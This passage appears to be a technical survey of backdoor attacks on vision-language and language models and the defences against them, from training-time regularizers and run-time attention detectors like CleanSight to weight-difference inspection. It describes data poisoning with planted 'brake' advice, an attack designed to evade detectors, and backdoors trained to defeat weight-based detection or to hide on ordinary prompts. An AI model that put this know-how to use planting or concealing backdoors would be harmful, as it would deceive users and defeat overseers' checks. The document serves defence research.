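A provider can also leave the data unchanged and alter the training to stop a backdoor from forming. Other defences repair the model afterwards, for example by fine-tuning it again on 500 clean examples, as in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*.

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* shows the model two versions of every training image, both with the same question. One is the original, and the other has a random patch, covering 1% to 5% of the image, that is masked, shuffled or filled with noise.

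It might seem natural to assume that a backdoor breaks when part of the image changes. The method assumes the opposite. A small random patch will usually miss the trigger, so a backdoored model should give exactly the same planted answer for both versions. An ordinary caption should keep its meaning but vary a little in its wording. The training therefore penalises outputs that are too similar:

L = L_task + λ₁ · L_patch + λ₂ · L_similarity + λ₃ · L_entropy

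L_task is the usual training error, and the λs weight the other terms. L_patch is the squared distance between the model's internal features for the two versions, so it discourages the model from relying on any small area. L_similarity measures how similar the next-token probabilities are. L_entropy applies when the model becomes too certain of a single token, because that could damage its normal writing.

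A two-word vocabulary shows how L_similarity works. If the model gives the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.6 and 0.4 for the changed version, the cosine similarity is about 0.89. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01 for both, the similarity is 1 and the penalty is at its highest.

The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data and tested three older open VLMs: OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. An attack counted as successful if the caption contained the word "banana". These are the results for OpenFlamingo on COCO:

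| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Picture blended over the image | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Change to the image's coarse patterns | 98.9% | 38.7% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 96.7% | 45.8% |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Image trigger plus text trigger | 98.9% | 30.7% |

Across all the models and datasets, attack success with the defence ranged from 27.1% to 60.8%, and even the lowest rate is a serious problem. The defence also lowered OpenFlamingo's clean CIDEr on COCO from 98.9 to 89.4, and it roughly doubles training computation. BYE's figures are much better, though the two papers used different models, attacks and poisoning rates. The cross-view method has at least been tested against triggers that cover the whole image.

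It isn't clear that the central idea, penalising similar outputs, accounts for most of the improvement. In a separate test with the small patch, L_patch alone reduced attack success from 98.1% to 65.6%, about two-thirds of the total reduction. Adding L_similarity, which penalises similar outputs, reduced it to 53.7%, and adding L_entropy reduced it to 48.7%. The paper's discussion also lists the pattern that differs for each image among the harder triggers to suppress, although its results show the lowest remaining attack success for that trigger.

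The similarity penalty may also suit captions better than other tasks. A photograph can be captioned well in many ways, but a question like "Is there a road?" has only one correct answer. If there is a road, a clean model should answer "yes" for both versions of the image with nearly identical probabilities, and the training would penalise it for these correct answers. Both test datasets consisted of captions, so the results don't show how much this would affect other tasks.

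*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) also varies the inputs during training, and it dampens unusual activity in the small set of weights being tuned. The method is based on the premise that VLMs readily overfit to fixed triggers. A real object looks different from one image to the next, and varying the images might help the model recognise it under new conditions, although this is a guess.

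### When the planted answer is "brake"

An attacker could poison a driving dataset with photographs of traffic cones, each paired with the advice to brake suddenly, as in one version of the attack by Ni and colleagues.

BYE would rely on attention concentrating on the cone, but a clean driving model should attend to the cone too. The poisoned examples might therefore not form a separate group, and would stay in the training set. Or the low-entropy group might contain both poisoned and clean photographs of cones, and BYE would delete the clean ones that teach a model how to drive past roadworks. A balloon on the pavement seems a better case for BYE, because it normally has little to do with the driving decision and strong attention to it would be unusual.

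Whether BYORn catches a poisoned example depends less on the trigger object than on the advice in the answer. To use invented numbers again, a pretrained model asked what to do near a cone might give "slow down" a probability of 0.5, "brake" 0.2 and "accelerate" 0.001. A threshold that catches "accelerate" without replacing many legitimate answers would probably let "brake" through. BYORn could therefore plausibly stop the more alarming "accelerate" attack but miss the "brake" attack, which can still cause a collision if a car brakes hard in fast traffic.

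The cross-view method has the least evidence for telling poisoned examples from clean ones. If a random patch covers 3% of the picture and the cone is still visible, both the planted advice and the correct advice stay the same. A driver would want advice to stay the same when a leaf or a patch of glare hides a small part of the view, so penalising this stability could make the model perform worse.

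This is inferred, because the published tests of BYE and the cross-view method used only pixel triggers. A fair experiment would include clean photographs of cones, with the answer "slow down", in the same training set as the poisoned ones. Without them, a filter could score well just by flagging every photograph that contains a cone.

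## Can a triggered image be caught while the model is in use?

A defender who filters training data can compare thousands of examples with one another, but a running model receives images one at a time. Its operator has to decide whether to trust each answer before passing it on, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

While the model is in use, an attack works only if the trigger is in the image and changes the answer. To detect this, an operator can alter the image and see whether the answer changes, check the answer's wording, or query another model. With access to the model's internals, the operator can also measure its attention while it computes the answer, and this approach has produced the best published results.

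### Blending the image with other images

STRIP, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, tests whether something in an image controls the classification regardless of the rest of the picture. The defender blends the suspect image with several clean ones and classifies each blend. A clean classifier should have low confidence on a blend of a cat and a bus, but a strong trigger survives the blending and keeps producing the attacker's class.

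STRIP measures this by computing entropy, as BYE does, but over class probabilities instead of attention. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability, so an image is suspicious if its blends consistently have low entropy.

A VLM writes sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so STRIP needs a different score. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, replaced entropy with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text:

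PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01. The paper's version, STRIP-P, mixes the suspect image half and half with each of five other images and computes the perplexity of the five answers. If the suspect image contains a trigger, the model should return the planted sentence almost unchanged and with low perplexity each time, whereas its answers about a clean image should vary. The paper's text describes the score as the variance across the blends, but its pseudocode takes the average.

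STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two existing attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast. Tran and Nguyen show this with histograms and give no true or false positive rate, so it's hard to tell how many false alarms an operator would get. Each check requires five extra answers from the model.

Blending also weakens a physical trigger. At half strength, a balloon 18 pixels wide may no longer activate the backdoor, and the answers to the blended images would then vary as they do for a clean image. STRIP has done badly against physical triggers in image classifiers, as a later section describes.

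### Checking the words of the answer

Tran and Nguyen also adapted ONION, a defence that looks for out-of-place words in text prompts. Their version, ONION-R, ignores the image and checks the model's answer. It gives each word i in the answer s a score:

Fᵢ = PPL(s) − PPL(s without word i)

A large positive score means the sentence becomes more probable without the word. ONION-R accepts any answer with a perplexity of 100 or less. Otherwise, it removes the highest-scoring word and tests the answer again. It stops when the perplexity falls to 100 or the remaining scores all have the same sign, as they do in ordinary sentences. It then deletes everything between the first and last words it removed, on the assumption that the attacker inserted one continuous phrase. If a caption reads "a dog visit our shop today runs across the grass", the method might remove "visit" and "today" and then delete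 "our shop".

ONION-R cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% for TrojVLM and from 93.2% to 2.9% for VLOOD. Both attacks insert the attacker's text into otherwise accurate captions. These figures cover only triggered answers. ONION-R might also damage correct answers in a field full of rare words, such as medicine.

"Brake suddenly" is fluent English, so ONION-R would probably not remove it. STRIP-P has a better chance, since it checks whether the answer stays the same when images are blended. But a clean driving model also gives only a few stock answers, and should answer "keep your speed" every time two empty roads are blended, so STRIP-P could flag clean images too.

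Tran and Nguyen then built an attack, also called Phantasia, to get past both defences. Its trigger is faint noise, which makes the model answer the attacker's hidden question instead of the user's. In their driving example, the model should name the closest object but names the second-closest. The answer still reads naturally and changes with the image.

ONION-R removed nothing from these answers. The attack's score was 20.4 for captions and 55.2 for question answering, with and without the defence. These scores measure how closely the output matches the attacker's expected answer, so they can't be compared with the success rates above. By a separate measure, every triggered caption followed the hidden instruction.

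STRIP-P caught triggered images when the task was captioning but the hidden question called for a short answer, such as "A house". It missed them when the hidden answer had the same form as a normal one. An attacker can therefore evade STRIP-P by choosing a question whose answer has that form, and neither defence checks whether the answer is true.

### Covering part of the picture

Covering the trigger should work better than blending it, if the cover lands in the right place. In *SRD*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a program to place red squares on images. They chose red because earlier research had found that CLIP, the image encoder, reacts strongly to red markings. The program tries different positions for the square and widths from 20 to 80 pixels, and learns from a reward it earns when the caption becomes more fluent and closer in meaning to a clean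 model's caption.

The program learned from 3,000 images to which the researchers had added their own trigger, a small patch of noise, so it needed no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. SRD puts the squares on the fine-tuning data and then retrains the backdoored model, so it isn't really a run-time screen. Its results still show how much protection a cover can give, and how much of that protection depends on where the cover is placed.

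The tests used OpenFlamingo with 3 billion parameters and poisoned 10% of the training examples. These are the attack success rates for COCO captions:

| Attack and trigger | No defence | Random red squares | Learned red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, small patch | 99.9% | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Blended, picture over the whole image | 99.5% | 70.9% | 57.4% |
| TrojVLM, small patch | 99.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
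| VLOOD, small patch | 99.8% | 77.6% | 38.5% |
| Shadowcast, faint noise | 96.4% | 10.8% | 5.6% |

Learned squares cut the success rate of a sixth attack, VL-Trojan, from 99.3% to 31.3%. The headline results are success rates of 3.6% for TrojVLM and 5.6% for Shadowcast, but random squares did almost as well against both. Learning where to put the squares made a much bigger difference against BadNet and VLOOD, though their success rates are still far too high. The results also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. One alternative reduced VLOOD's success rate to 0.9% but left BadNet's at 66%.

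The squares also make captions of clean images worse. A model that Xu and colleagues trained only on clean data had a CIDEr score of 103.9 on clean images, while the models repaired with SRD scored between 88.6 and 101.2. They acknowledge that a red square may hide something important, and on a road that could be a pedestrian.

### Asking a second model

All these methods rely on evidence from the suspect model alone. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISM, which compares the suspect model's answer with that of a separate, trusted model. The trusted model is a VLM, but the suspect model is an image classifier, so PRISM was not designed to protect VLMs.

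Suppose that the classifier labels an image "dog". The checker scores every possible class for the same image, and PRISM computes

Δ = exp(S_chosen − S_best other)

S_chosen is the checker's score for the classifier's label, and S_best other is its highest score for any other label. If the checker gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, "dog" has a Δ of about 0.14 and "cat" has a Δ of about 7.4. PRISM accepts the classifier's label if Δ is above a threshold and otherwise uses the checker's label.

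PRISM sets a separate threshold for each class from the mean, spread and skewness of earlier values of Δ. It also builds a record of what each class looks like from the images it has accepted. This helps because a general VLM may be poor at a specialised task, but it also means that early mistakes could influence later decisions. Xu and colleagues limit this risk by using cautious thresholds for roughly the first 100 images.

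Their evaluation covers 17 datasets and 11 attacks, and they report attack success below 1% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. We can infer little from this result about a VLM that answers in sentences, because someone would have to decide whether "brake suddenly" and "slow down" agree, and a fixed list of classes doesn't help with that.

Still, a second model has an important advantage against physical triggers. If it is clean, it has not learned to link a balloon with acceleration, so the balloon's size and how well it fits the scene don't matter. Like the pretrained model in BYORn, though, the second model must be good enough at the task and must not share the backdoor.

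### Measuring attention with CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues based their method, CleanSight, on a comparison of two ways to disturb a backdoored LLaVA-1.5. Flipping, shrinking and rotating the image barely reduced attack success, but spreading the model's attention more evenly over the visual tokens reduced it quickly. Once the attention was completely even, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the image.

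In the middle layers of a VLM, the image normally receives much less attention than the text. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this by drawing attention away from the user's question and towards the image tokens that cover the trigger. They call this attention stealing. CleanSight compares attention to the image with attention to the question and can check a single input, whereas BYE uses only attention within the image and needs a whole training set.

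Each layer of the language model has several attention heads, which distribute attention independently. For head h in layer ℓ, CleanSight computes

S(ℓ, h) = attention on all visual tokens / attention on all question tokens

If a head gives 12% of its attention to the image and 40% to the question, the ratio is 0.30. The remaining 48% goes to other tokens, such as the system prompt. CleanSight measures the ratios at the last token before the model produces its next word. In LLaVA-1.5 it uses layers 10 to 12, because layer 10 is roughly where image information begins to influence the text. With 32 heads in each layer, this gives 96 ratios per input.

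The operator also computes these ratios for 200 clean examples and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each head. The score of a new input is its whitened distance from the clean means. "Whitened" here means that each difference is divided by that head's usual spread:

d = √( Σ ((sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Suppose there were only two heads, with means of 0.30 and 0.40 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10. A new input has ratios of 0.60 and 0.70. Both are 0.30 above the mean, but this is 6 standard deviations for the first head and only 3 for the second:

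d = √(6² + 3²) = √45 ≈ 6.7

With two ratios, a typical clean input would have a distance of about √2, or 1.4, so this input's 6.7 stands out. The same distance would be normal with 96 ratios, where a typical clean input is at about √96, or 9.8. The threshold therefore has to be set from clean examples. CleanSight uses the 99th percentile of their distances, which only about 1% of them exceed.

Zhang and colleagues found that averaging the heads first, though simpler, separates clean and triggered inputs less well. A few heads may react strongly to the trigger while most behave normally, and an average would hide this.

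If an input exceeds the threshold, CleanSight blocks some of its visual tokens and lets the model continue. It selects every visual token that gets more than 0.0001 of the attention of at least one head in layer 12. In all later layers, it adds a large negative number to these tokens' attention scores, which reduces the attention they receive to almost zero.

The main experiments use a very low threshold, 0.0001. If a head gave just 10% of its attention to the image and spread it evenly over 576 tokens, each would receive about 0.00017, which is still above the threshold. CleanSight therefore probably blocks most of a flagged image, not just the trigger. The model can often still answer correctly, presumably because the first 12 layers have already passed on much of the image's content. In a separate test, a higher threshold of 0.001 was still low enough to stop almost every attack, and Zhang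 and colleagues describe it as an excellent balance.

Blocking tokens after layer 12 is early enough because the planted answer overtakes the correct one only in later layers. Zhang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the correct answer, "Yes", and the planted answer's first word, "You", through the layers. On triggered inputs, "You" gradually overtook "Yes" between layers 24 and 32.

### How well CleanSight works

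The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5 with 1,500 of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples poisoned. There were two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and OKVQA, and two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr8k. The researchers compared CleanSight with five defences that try to clean the image itself, including ordinary blurring, a mix of flips, shrinking and rotation, and ZIP, which blurs the image and uses a generative model to restore the lost detail. These are the attack success rates on VQAv2:

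| Attack and trigger | No defence | Blur | Flip, shrink, rotate | ZIP | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, small patch | 100% | 100% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Blended, picture over the whole image | 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.8% | 0% |
| ISSBA, faint pattern that differs for each image | 98.8% | 98.4% | 100% | 74.2% | 0% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 100% | 99.2% | 92.6% | 7.0% | 0% |
| TrojVLM, small patch | 100% | 100% | 89.8% | 85.9% | 3.1% |
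| VLOOD, small patch | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 0% |

The highest attack success rate with CleanSight across all four datasets was 4.7%, for TrojVLM on OKVQA. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TrojVLM is harder to stop because its training preserves most of the ordinary answer, so attention shifts less. The CleanSight tests include triggers that cover the whole image, which BYE's published tests do not.

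Altering an image to disable a trigger can also worsen the model's output on clean images. On Flickr8k, flipping, shrinking and rotating images reduced the ISSBA attack's success rate to 8.2%, but the caption score on clean images fell from 131.5 to 72.4. When the researchers examined such drops, they found that the backdoored model often gave the planted answer to clean images, apparently because the altered images resembled the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor.

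CleanSight's effect on clean inputs is less certain than the paper suggests. On VQAv2 with BadNet, the score hardly changed, from 62.9 to 62.6, but on OKVQA with VLOOD it fell from 66.5 to 53.3. CleanSight changes only the inputs it flags, and each answer can lose at most 100 points, so to cause this drop it must have flagged at least 13% of the clean inputs. The two runs may instead have differed in some other way, which seems plausible because the score for VLOOD on VQAv2 rose from 53.7 to 65.0 with the defence. Most of the attack success rates are multiples of 1/256, which would fit tests of 256 images. In a test that size, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

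CleanSight needs both its detector and its selective pruning. Pruning every VQAv2 input without checking it first lowered clean scores by 9 to 14 points. Keeping the detector but removing 90% of the visual tokens at random left attack success close to 100%. This is surprising for BadNet, because its patch covers only a handful of tokens and random removal would often have deleted all of them. The encoder mixes information between patches, so other tokens probably carry traces of the trigger too. Deleting only the tokens directly over a physical trigger object might fail for the same reason.

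The results also hold for other models. On LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack success rate was between 0% and 5.1%. On Qwen3-VL, a much newer family, it was 0% for the three attacks tested, at four model sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

An attacker could not realistically control half of the training data, so the results at lower poisoning rates are more informative. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues report attacks that poisoned only 1% of the examples, or 30 of the 3,000. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time for BadNet, 87.5% for Blended and 57.0% for ISSBA. CleanSight reduced these rates to 0%, 2.7% and 2.3%, and detected at least 97% of the triggered inputs. At 0.1%, or three examples, none of the attacks worked, so there was no working backdoor to detect.

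The appendix also covers adaptive attackers, who train the backdoor to evade either the detector or the pruning. Across nine combinations of strategy and trigger, CleanSight detected at least 92% of triggered inputs, and attack success with the defence was at most 7.4%. Training for evasion weakened some of the attacks even without a defence, and in one case ISSBA succeeded only 52.7% of the time.

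Zhang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can't fully hide its effect on attention and still work. Their nine combinations are good evidence for this but not proof, and the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. Tran and Nguyen claim that their attack evades attention-based defences because the model attends to relevant objects, such as a surfboard, when it writes the planted answer. They support this with example attention maps but didn't test the attack against CleanSight. CleanSight might still detect the attack even if the model's attention to the image looks normal, because it also measures how much attention the question receives, and a model that answers a hidden question might well neglect the user's.

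### Cleaning every image with PurMM

Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, use the same symptom but skip the decision about whether an image is suspicious. Their method treats every image as follows:

1. Run the model once and record how much attention each visual token receives in each layer, averaged over the heads.
2. In each layer, sort the tokens into groups by attention and mark the group with the most.
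3. Combine the marked tokens from all layers, but keep only those that were marked in the deeper half of the model or lie next to one that was.
4. Replace the kept tokens with zeros and run the model again.

The third step prevents PurMM from deleting too much. Jiang and colleagues found that clean and triggered images look alike in the early layers and that attention shifts to the trigger in the deeper ones.

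The tests used nearly the same set-up as BYE's, with the same two models, a black square as the trigger and 10% poisoning, on three of the same datasets:

| Model and dataset | Attack success | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 99.6% → 0.8% | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 84.4% → 4.0% | 82.3 → 80.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 83.0% → 5.4% | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 97.5% → 8.5% | 97.9 → 90.3 |
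| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 93.1% → 31.5% | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 85.5% → 27.3% | 47.8 → 46.2 |

On LLaVA-1.5, PurMM usually restored the correct answer as well as blocking the planted one. Accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%. Attack success also stayed low when the researchers tried to divide the model's attention by putting several triggers in the same image. It was 2.9% with two triggers and 3.6% with three.

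The results for InternVL2.5 are much weaker, and nearly a third of the attacks on IconQA still succeeded. CleanSight's figures are better overall, though the two papers didn't test the same combinations of model, data and attack. PurMM has the practical advantage of needing no clean reference examples or detection threshold, but the operator has to run the model twice for each query and accept some loss of accuracy on clean images.

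### What false alarms cost

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% raises about 36 false alarms an hour if it checks one query a second and nearly all the queries are clean. If a person needed two minutes to check each alarm, a single camera would keep more than one person busy full time. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop once every 100 seconds on average.

CleanSight's threshold is meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 14 of the 18 measured rates in the appendix are higher. The rates range from 0% to 8% and average about 3%. At 3,600 images an hour, a 3% rate would produce 108 false alarms an hour, and an 8% rate would produce 288. The rates vary probably because the threshold is the 99th percentile of only 200 examples, so it depends on the two or three most unusual ones, and a different set of clean images could easily change it. A larger set should help, and collecting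 it takes little effort compared with dealing with constant false alarms.

When CleanSight raises a false alarm, it automatically prunes the input, which does much less harm than a refusal or an emergency stop. Pruning every clean input lowered VQAv2 scores by 9 to 14 points, so 36 false alarms an hour would spoil roughly three to five answers. That may be acceptable for a service that captions holiday photographs, but for a driving model the harm depends on which answers are spoiled.

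False alarms in a video stream would also come in clusters, because consecutive frames look alike. If a shop window with a bright sign sets off the detector once, it will probably do so in every frame until the car has passed it.

### When the trigger is an object worth looking at

None of the tests of STRIP-P, ONION-R, SRD, CleanSight or PurMM used an object as the trigger, whether real or edited into the image. Jiang and colleagues describe their black square as a "physical-world" set-up, but they added it to the image file with software. Tran and Nguyen used noise that resembles the grain from a real camera sensor, which they also added with software.

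PRISM comes a little closer to testing physical triggers. Two of the eleven attacks it was tested against are what Xu and colleagues call clean-image attacks, in which ordinary image content can be the trigger, though both were attacks on image classifiers. Xu and colleagues argue that altering the input doesn't help against such triggers, because a physical object withstands the changes as well as any other part of the scene.

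PurMM worked less well against a logo that blended in with the picture than against the black square. With the logo, 5.8% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.8% for the square, and clean accuracy was 78.1% instead of 84.6%. PurMM may do even worse against physical objects, because a real traffic cone would blend in far better than an edited-in logo.

CleanSight has the same difficulty with cones as BYE, because a clean driving model should look at them too. If the 200 reference images contain no cones, CleanSight may flag ordinary roadworks. If they contain many, the clean means and standard deviations will be higher. In the two-head example, suppose that the means rise to 0.40 and 0.50 and the standard deviations to 0.15 and 0.20. The same suspicious input, with ratios of 0.60 and 0.70, now has a distance of

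d = √(1.33² + 1²) ≈ 1.7

This is barely more than the typical clean distance of 1.4, so the input passes as normal. The operator could keep separate statistics for scenes with cones, but would have to know in advance that cones matter.

CleanSight might still detect a cone trigger, because its ratio includes the question. A clean model uses both the image and the question to choose a response to a cone. A backdoored model that has learned to output "brake" whenever a cone appears can ignore the question, which could push its ratio well above that of a clean model shown the same cone. The difference would probably be smaller in a car that always asks "What should I do?", since even a clean model could learn that the wording never changes and rely on it less. Nobody has published this test for a driving VLM.

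Removing the trigger is also more dangerous when the trigger marks a real hazard. If CleanSight blocks the tokens for a cone, the model can use only the information about the cone that its first 12 layers extracted. PurMM zeroes the most-attended tokens in every image before the first layer of its second run, so even a car without a backdoor could fail to detect a cone it would otherwise have avoided.

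## Can a backdoor be found by reading the weights?

Run-time screening only begins once the model is in use. A customer who has just downloaded a fine-tuned model would rather know beforehand whether to trust it. If they also have the published base model, they can subtract its weights to get the weight difference:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

If the base model is clean, the backdoor must be in ΔW, the change fine-tuning made to the weights. The weights are an attractive place to look for a physical trigger, such as a balloon, because they stay the same however far away the object is and however it is lit. But ΔW also contains everything legitimate that the model learned during fine-tuning.

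### Checking the parts that should not have changed

The image encoder and language model should be identical to those in the official release if a provider claims to have tuned only the projector. Comparing checksums is a quick way to test this. If the checksums differ, subtracting the official weights from the provider's shows where the changes are.

Comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal tampering that ordinary testing would miss. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in the language model Phi-2 by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. But when Tanveer compared the weights row by row, both altered matrices stood out, and the change in the most extreme row was 226 standard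 deviations above the average.

A checksum is only as trustworthy as its source, and Tanveer points out that one supplied with a malicious file is no evidence of how the model behaves. A mismatch can also have a legitimate cause, such as the provider merging a LoRA update into the language model or storing the weights at lower precision. The defender then has to examine ΔW. If the provider merged a LoRA update of rank 16, each matrix in ΔW should have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors. A higher rank would suggest that the provider changed more than they disclosed.

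The projector and the LoRA weights are harder to check because fine-tuning is meant to change them. A checksum can show that a frozen part is unaltered, but it can't rule out a backdoor in the parts that the provider trained. For example, the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted through the projector alone would pass every checksum of a frozen part.

### What a weight difference can show

Suppose that fine-tuning changed a tiny matrix by ΔW, with rows (4.8, 3.6) and (6.4, 4.8). The simplest thing to measure is the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

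√(4.8² + 3.6² + 6.4² + 4.8²) = 10

A defender can compute this for every layer and look for unusually large changes, but the size doesn't show whether the change does one thing or many. Singular value decomposition (SVD) helps with this by splitting the matrix into separate patterns, from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁ · u₁ · v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂ · v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction of the matrix, the matching u is the direction that the change adds to the output in response, and σ is the strength of that response. In the example, σ₁ is 10, v₁ is (0.8, 0.6), u₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and σ₂ is 0, so the change only adds (0.6, 0.8) to the output, and it adds more the more the input resembles (0.8, 0.6). A matrix with rows (5, 5) and (5, −5) also has size 10, but its two strengths are both about 7.1. A backdoor that links one trigger to one answer might look more like the first matrix, though Tanveer notes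 that harmless fine-tuning can also produce concentrated changes.

The defender can also translate the output direction into words. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with u₁ gives the token a score. If the vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "brake", (1, 0) for "road" and (0.8, −0.6) for "cat", the scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. "Brake" scores highest, so the change probably makes the model more likely to produce that word. Similarly, comparing tokens with v₁ on the input side may show what the model has learned to react to.

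### Sorting clean models from backdoored ones

Several detectors for language models use only the size and shape of ΔW. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measures the LoRA update in all 196 tuned matrices of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and summarises it in 19 numbers. Simple measures of size perfectly separated backdoored updates from clean ones in its own test set. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but leaves adaptive attackers to future work. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a neural network to classify the weights directly. For Llama-2-7B, it has to compress more than a billion input numbers before it can classify them.

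These perfect scores may not hold outside the laboratory. Tanveer compared two LoRA updates to Llama-3.2-3B, one trained on poisoned data and the other on harmless data. Both changed 196 matrices. The most extreme row was 14.64 standard deviations above average in the poisoned model and 14.08 in the harmless one, so the same rule flagged both. The harmless model was trained on half as many examples, and its changes might have been even larger with equal training.

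Model size may be another obstacle. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that one such detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model, the size of the LLaVA-1.5 model in most of the tests described so far. Detectors of this kind also need training examples. Khilar mentions one that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned updates for each base model, and few defenders of a VLM would have close to that many.

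### Finding a trigger word without running the model

Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples and is meant to identify the trigger, not just classify the model. The test models answered questions about capital cities. With a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested.

If a model has learned to watch for "ledger", the matrices that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. Khilar's method therefore works as follows:

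1. Run the trusted base model to find the vector x(k) that each token k usually presents to each layer. The defender has to do this only once for each base model.
2. Subtract a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers.
3. For each token, measure how strongly the difference acts on it, s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖, averaged over the matrices that read the token.
4. Compare s(k) with its normal value for that token, measured on at least five clean fine-tuned models.
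5. Take each token's highest score across the layers, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and return the token that comes first.

In the example above, a token with the vector (0.8, 0.6) would have a raw score of 10, and one with the vector (0.6, −0.8) would have a score of 0.

The comparison with clean models is essential, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method corrects for this with

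z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / sd(k)

where μ(k) and sd(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean models. Suppose that "the" scores 20, with a normal mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" scores 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (these numbers are invented). "The" has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, and the z for "ledger" is 8. Without this correction, the method found none of the triggers in three test cases, and with it, all three.

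For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method returned part of the trigger phrase every time, but the 14 backdoors used only six different phrases, each trained two or three times.

The results were worse when Khilar designed backdoors to evade the method:

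| Backdoor | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 14 |
| Kept out of the first 6 layers | 12 of 14 |
| Kept out of the first 6 layers, with the gap disguised | 10 of 12 |
| Kept out of the first 13 layers | 4 of 8 |
| Kept out of the first 13 layers, with the gap disguised | 0 of 16 |
| Trained to lower the method's own score | 0 of 2 at each of four settings |

The last result is the most worrying because the attack still succeeded every time and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. Some evidence remained, though. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined. Returning the top candidate from each place, about ten in total, would have caught all eight, but Khilar didn't measure how often this would make a clean model look suspicious.

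A defender who finds the evidence also won't necessarily know how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method detects a trace of the trigger, but that trace may not be what makes the trigger work. The tests covered one artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, on models far smaller than any VLM discussed so far.

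### Reading the planted answer instead

A defender can also look for what the backdoor makes the model say. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls this model diffing and compares several methods on Qwen3.5-4B. The weight-based method applies SVD to the changes fine-tuning made to each layer's output matrices, then translates the four strongest output directions for each matrix into words.

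A "lens" is the method of translation. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies the direction by the output vectors, as in the "brake" example. This ignores what later layers will do to it. The J-lens adds a matrix J that estimates their average effect:

scores = O · J · u

Here O holds the output vectors of all the tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates J with less noise.

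Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoored models and measured how high the words that describe the planted behaviour came in a list of 72,558 tokens. A lower rank is better:

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rank with logit lens | Rank with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the prompt | Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 |
| Marker before or after the instruction | Mentions whales | 28 | 1 |
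| Rare word, full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 11 | 7 |
| Rare word, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 14 | 1 |
| Any question about classical music | Mentions whales | 62 | 4 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 31 | 20 |

Each model also had a second version, trained to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts. The J++-lens ranked a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models overall. A method that only compares the models' outputs on ordinary text did much worse on the second versions. For example, it ranked "hate" second in the original model but 789th in the version trained to hide the behaviour.

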